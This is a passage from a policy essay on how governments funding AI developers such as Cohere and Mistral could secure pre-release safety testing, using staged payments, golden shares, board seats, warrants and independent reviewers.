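As a customer, a government can demand tests, audits and incident reports, but these would protect other users only if the contract covered every copy of the model. Purchase contracts can include terms that benefit people other than the buyer. Britain's support for the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, for example, came with a promise not to profit during the pandemic, and Venugopalan credits this promise and the advance orders with getting the vaccine to 170 countries at affordable prices.

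Britain could ask for so much because it was paying for research, trials and doses in an emergency. A ministry that buys an AI office assistant has less to offer. A clause requiring the company to report incidents would also miss many failures in software that runs on customers' own machines, unless the customers had to report them too.

Providing public computing time would give a government some control before a dangerous model exists. The operator of a public supercomputer could demand a risk assessment before training starts, then release computing time in blocks, with a test of the unfinished model after each one. A cluster of 5,000 chips like those that trained Mistral Large 3, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, would take about two months to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Two-week blocks would allow about four tests in that time.

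Developers could avoid checks on public computers by renting computers elsewhere. Mistral has its own data centre and Cohere rents from CoreWeave, so neither would accept slow or intrusive checks unless the public machine was much cheaper. Requiring checks would work better for smaller developers and for projects such as EUROPA, which will train its model on the EU's public supercomputers.

### A seat on the board

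Directors see a company's plans early. If the French state had had a seat on Mistral's board in 2025, it might not have needed to ask the company whether the rumours about Apple were true. The state can get a board seat with a stake even smaller than the one its investment bank, Bpifrance, reportedly holds in Mistral. When an American investor bought half of Opella, the maker of the painkiller Doliprane, in April 2025, Bpifrance took 1.8 per cent and obtained a board seat and guarantees that some medicines would stay in production in France, according to Freshfields' *The rise of golden shares*.

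France had a stronger position with Opella because a foreign buyer wanted a politically sensitive deal to go through. France could make a similar demand if a non-European investor needed permission to take control of Mistral.

A single director can be outvoted and may not be free to tell ministers what the board discusses. Ordinary shares can come with tighter restrictions. The US government, for example, has to vote its Intel shares as the board recommends, except on matters affecting its agreement or relationship with the company. For safety, an observer without a vote might be more useful than a director, provided the agreement let the observer pass test results to the safety institute. The observer would still have no power to act if the company ignored the results.

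### A veto over named events

The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The government can use the share to block cuts to promised investment, a change of name or headquarters, the transfer of production or jobs abroad, certain plant closures and large purchases of American competitors, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The share pays no dividend.

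Two British defence companies have older golden shares with much narrower powers. BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) prevent the company from changing its rules on foreign shareholdings and directors' citizenship without the government's written consent. Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) require consent before the company sells its submarine nuclear business, or any part worth at least a quarter of it. Neither share carries a vote on anything else.

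An AI developer could copy BAE's arrangement. Its articles could require it to give an outside institute six weeks to test any model above a certain level of capability before the company publishes the weights. The golden share would only stop the company from deleting that rule. Ministers would have no say over individual releases, so they would not need the expertise to judge them. If the company planned to break the rule, the government would have to get a court order before the weights were published.

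In the EU, such a share would also have to survive a legal challenge, because EU law protects the free movement of capital and national vetoes can discourage investors from other countries. The European Court of Justice ruled on golden shares 18 times between 2000 and 2013, and only two arrangements survived, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the corporate governance institute ECGI. Under the test as Bower summarises it, a government has to show that it is protecting an important public interest, that companies can know the precise criteria in advance, that courts can review its decisions and that no milder measure would work.

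Two European Court of Justice rulings from June 2002 help to show what powers over companies a government can lawfully keep. France lost a case over its rule that investors needed the minister's approval to own more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The complaint was that France had set no precise, objective criteria for approval. Belgium won a case about its gas supply because, the court explained, its government could object only after the company had made a decision, within strict time limits and with written reasons that a court could review.

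A French veto over Mistral's releases would therefore need a published capability threshold, a short deadline and a right of appeal. Even then, a court might find the veto unnecessary because the European Commission can already restrict a dangerous model under the AI Act. France could reply that the Act requires testing only for models with systemic risk. Canada is outside the EU and has no general AI law, so a golden share in Cohere would face fewer legal obstacles and fill a larger gap in regulation.

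### Redrafting the C$1.6 billion investment

If Canada could renegotiate the whole investment, it could keep the promises on jobs and headquarters and also make each payment depend on a safety measure. The amounts and deadlines below are illustrative.

| Payment | What Cohere does first | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| C$300m | Publishes limits for dangerous abilities and signs an access agreement with the safety institute | The institute |
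| C$350m | Gives the institute its next major model six weeks before release, with and without safeguards | The institute |
| C$350m | Answers every serious finding in writing and publishes a summary before releasing that model | An independent reviewer |
| C$300m | Passes an outside audit of how it protects its models from theft and reports incidents | The auditor |
| C$300m | Gives the same access and answers for every major release over two more years | An independent reviewer |

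Most of these payments reward Cohere for giving access and responding to problems, not for getting a good result. If C$350 million depended on a clean report, Cohere would have a reason to hide flaws and the institute would come under pressure to overlook them. The institute would also have to keep to the six weeks, so that it could not delay a release by working slowly.

The contract would need to define a "major model", or Cohere could call every release a minor update. The definition could cover any model whose weights Cohere planned to publish, and any model trained with at least twice as much computing power as the last one the institute tested.

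Cohere should also get more time to meet its other deadlines when it has to fix a flaw. If the fix took three months, the company would get three more months to reach its revenue targets.

Withholding an instalment would hurt Cohere less than the amounts suggest, because Cohere has to give Canada shares in return for the money. If another investor paid the same price for the shares, Cohere would lose almost nothing. If it had to sell C$350 million of shares at a 10 per cent discount, it would lose C$35 million. A six-week delay for the test could cost more than that, in which case Cohere might prefer to skip the test. Cohere's entire revenue over six weeks would be about C$70 million at most, based on the highest estimate for September 2026, and the delay would cost much less than this because existing customers would keep paying.

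Canada could increase the penalty with a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price. The US government holds a warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at US$20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent. If Intel shares were trading at US$30 then, the government could gain about US$2.4 billion at the expense of the other shareholders.

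Canada could hold a warrant letting it buy C$100 million worth of Cohere shares for a token price if the company released a major model without the agreed testing. Added to the C$35 million discount, the warrant would bring the cost of breaking the agreement to about C$135 million for Cohere and its other shareholders. The warrant could also remain valid after Canada pays the last instalment, when the government would otherwise have little left to withhold.

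### Would Canada really withhold a payment?

Canada would find it hard to withhold a payment if Cohere needed the money to survive. South Korea closely monitored the heavy industries it supported in the 1970s, but it also rescued companies in financial trouble, as Mazzucato and Rodrik note. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to fear losing a payment.

Private investors are supplying most of Cohere's C$7 billion round, so withholding Canada's C$350 million would embarrass ministers more than it would endanger the company. If those investors left, Cohere would need Canada's money more, but the government would also be more afraid of letting the company fail.

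Smaller penalties could therefore be more effective. If Cohere thought Canada was only 10 per cent likely to impose a C$300 million penalty, the expected cost would be C$30 million. A C$50 million penalty with a 90 per cent chance of being imposed would have an expected cost of C$45 million, and ministers would find it easier to defend in public.

The contract could also require the Canada Development Investment Corporation, which buys the shares, to withhold payment until it receives the reviewer's certificate. To pay without one, a minister would have to waive the condition publicly and give Parliament the reasons. Ministers would then risk embarrassment whether they excused Cohere or punished it.

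None of this could stop a future government from rewriting the contract, as Washington did with Intel. But if the original terms were public, the opposition and the press would at least notice the change.

### Who should decide whether Cohere has complied?

Mazzucato and Rodrik argue that officials have to be close enough to companies to understand them and independent enough to discipline them. The same people may struggle to do both. The institute's researchers would spend weeks with Cohere's engineers, but they aren't independent, because they work for the government that sponsors the company. An outside reviewer should therefore decide whether Cohere has answered the institute's findings. Parliament could appoint the reviewer for a fixed term, or Canada could ask Britain's AI Security Institute to do the job.

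The OECD advises governments to separate ownership from regulation, and the AI Act already does this for Mistral by leaving enforcement to the Commission. The Commission is not completely neutral, since it funds the EUROPA consortium and is planning a fund that could buy stakes in AI companies, but unlike the French government, it is not closely identified with Mistral's success. The Act also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, while conditions on public money bind only the companies that accept it.

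Publishing the safety terms would let outsiders check whether anyone was enforcing them. Anyone can read the British government's rights in the articles of association of BAE and Rolls-Royce, although both companies do secret defence work. By contrast, the national security agreement behind the US Steel golden share is not public, so outsiders have had to rely on a company summary, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*.

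Canada also plans a C$500 million Tech Growth Fund that will sometimes take stakes in AI companies, BetaKit reported. If applicants knew the safety conditions in advance, they would find it harder to negotiate them away.

### Would the terms do more harm than good?

Safety conditions could drive a developer away, since Cohere and Mistral both have foreign investors to turn to, but a company could also refuse the money and stay in the country. If a company refused Canada's money, Canada would get no safety tests but would keep C$1.6 billion, which it could spend on independent testing or on another developer.

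Governments can also relax terms that prove too burdensome. Britain removed its 49.5 per cent limit on total foreign shareholdings in BAE and Rolls-Royce, which made it easier for American investors to buy shares, as Gill reported, but Rolls-Royce's articles of association still protect its nuclear business. Canada could likewise shorten the six weeks if the tests proved easy, while keeping its access before release.

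Small companies such as Cohere have more reason to complain about the burden. Badly designed conditions can make public support too burdensome to accept, according to the NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, and Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that a long list of detailed requirements can stifle innovation. To reduce the burden, the government could pay for the institute's tests, limit them to major models and set the goal without dictating how Cohere should reach it. Cohere would still lose time, perhaps just as a competitor released a better product, which is why the government would be paying it to accept the conditions.

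The danger of letting politicians decide on model releases is harder to remove. A minister could delay a model because it gave unflattering answers about the government, or approve a risky one before an election. The president personally holds the golden share in US Steel. In November 2025, Trump told the company that he had chosen an official to exercise the share's powers and had appointed a director. Fortune (2025) noted that the White House was prepared to intervene aggressively in a private company while promising to cut regulation.

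The redrafted Cohere agreement would give ministers no vote on releases. The institute would test, Cohere would respond and the reviewer would decide only whether both had followed the agreement. If the government kept a veto for extreme cases, the veto could have a deadline. Rolls-Royce, for example, can change certain definitions in its articles of association if the government does not object within 20 business days. Someone would still have to decide which flaws were serious, and a government could appoint a reviewer who shared its views. But ministers can already use private phone calls to influence a company they fund, whereas under the agreement they would have to overrule a named reviewer in public.
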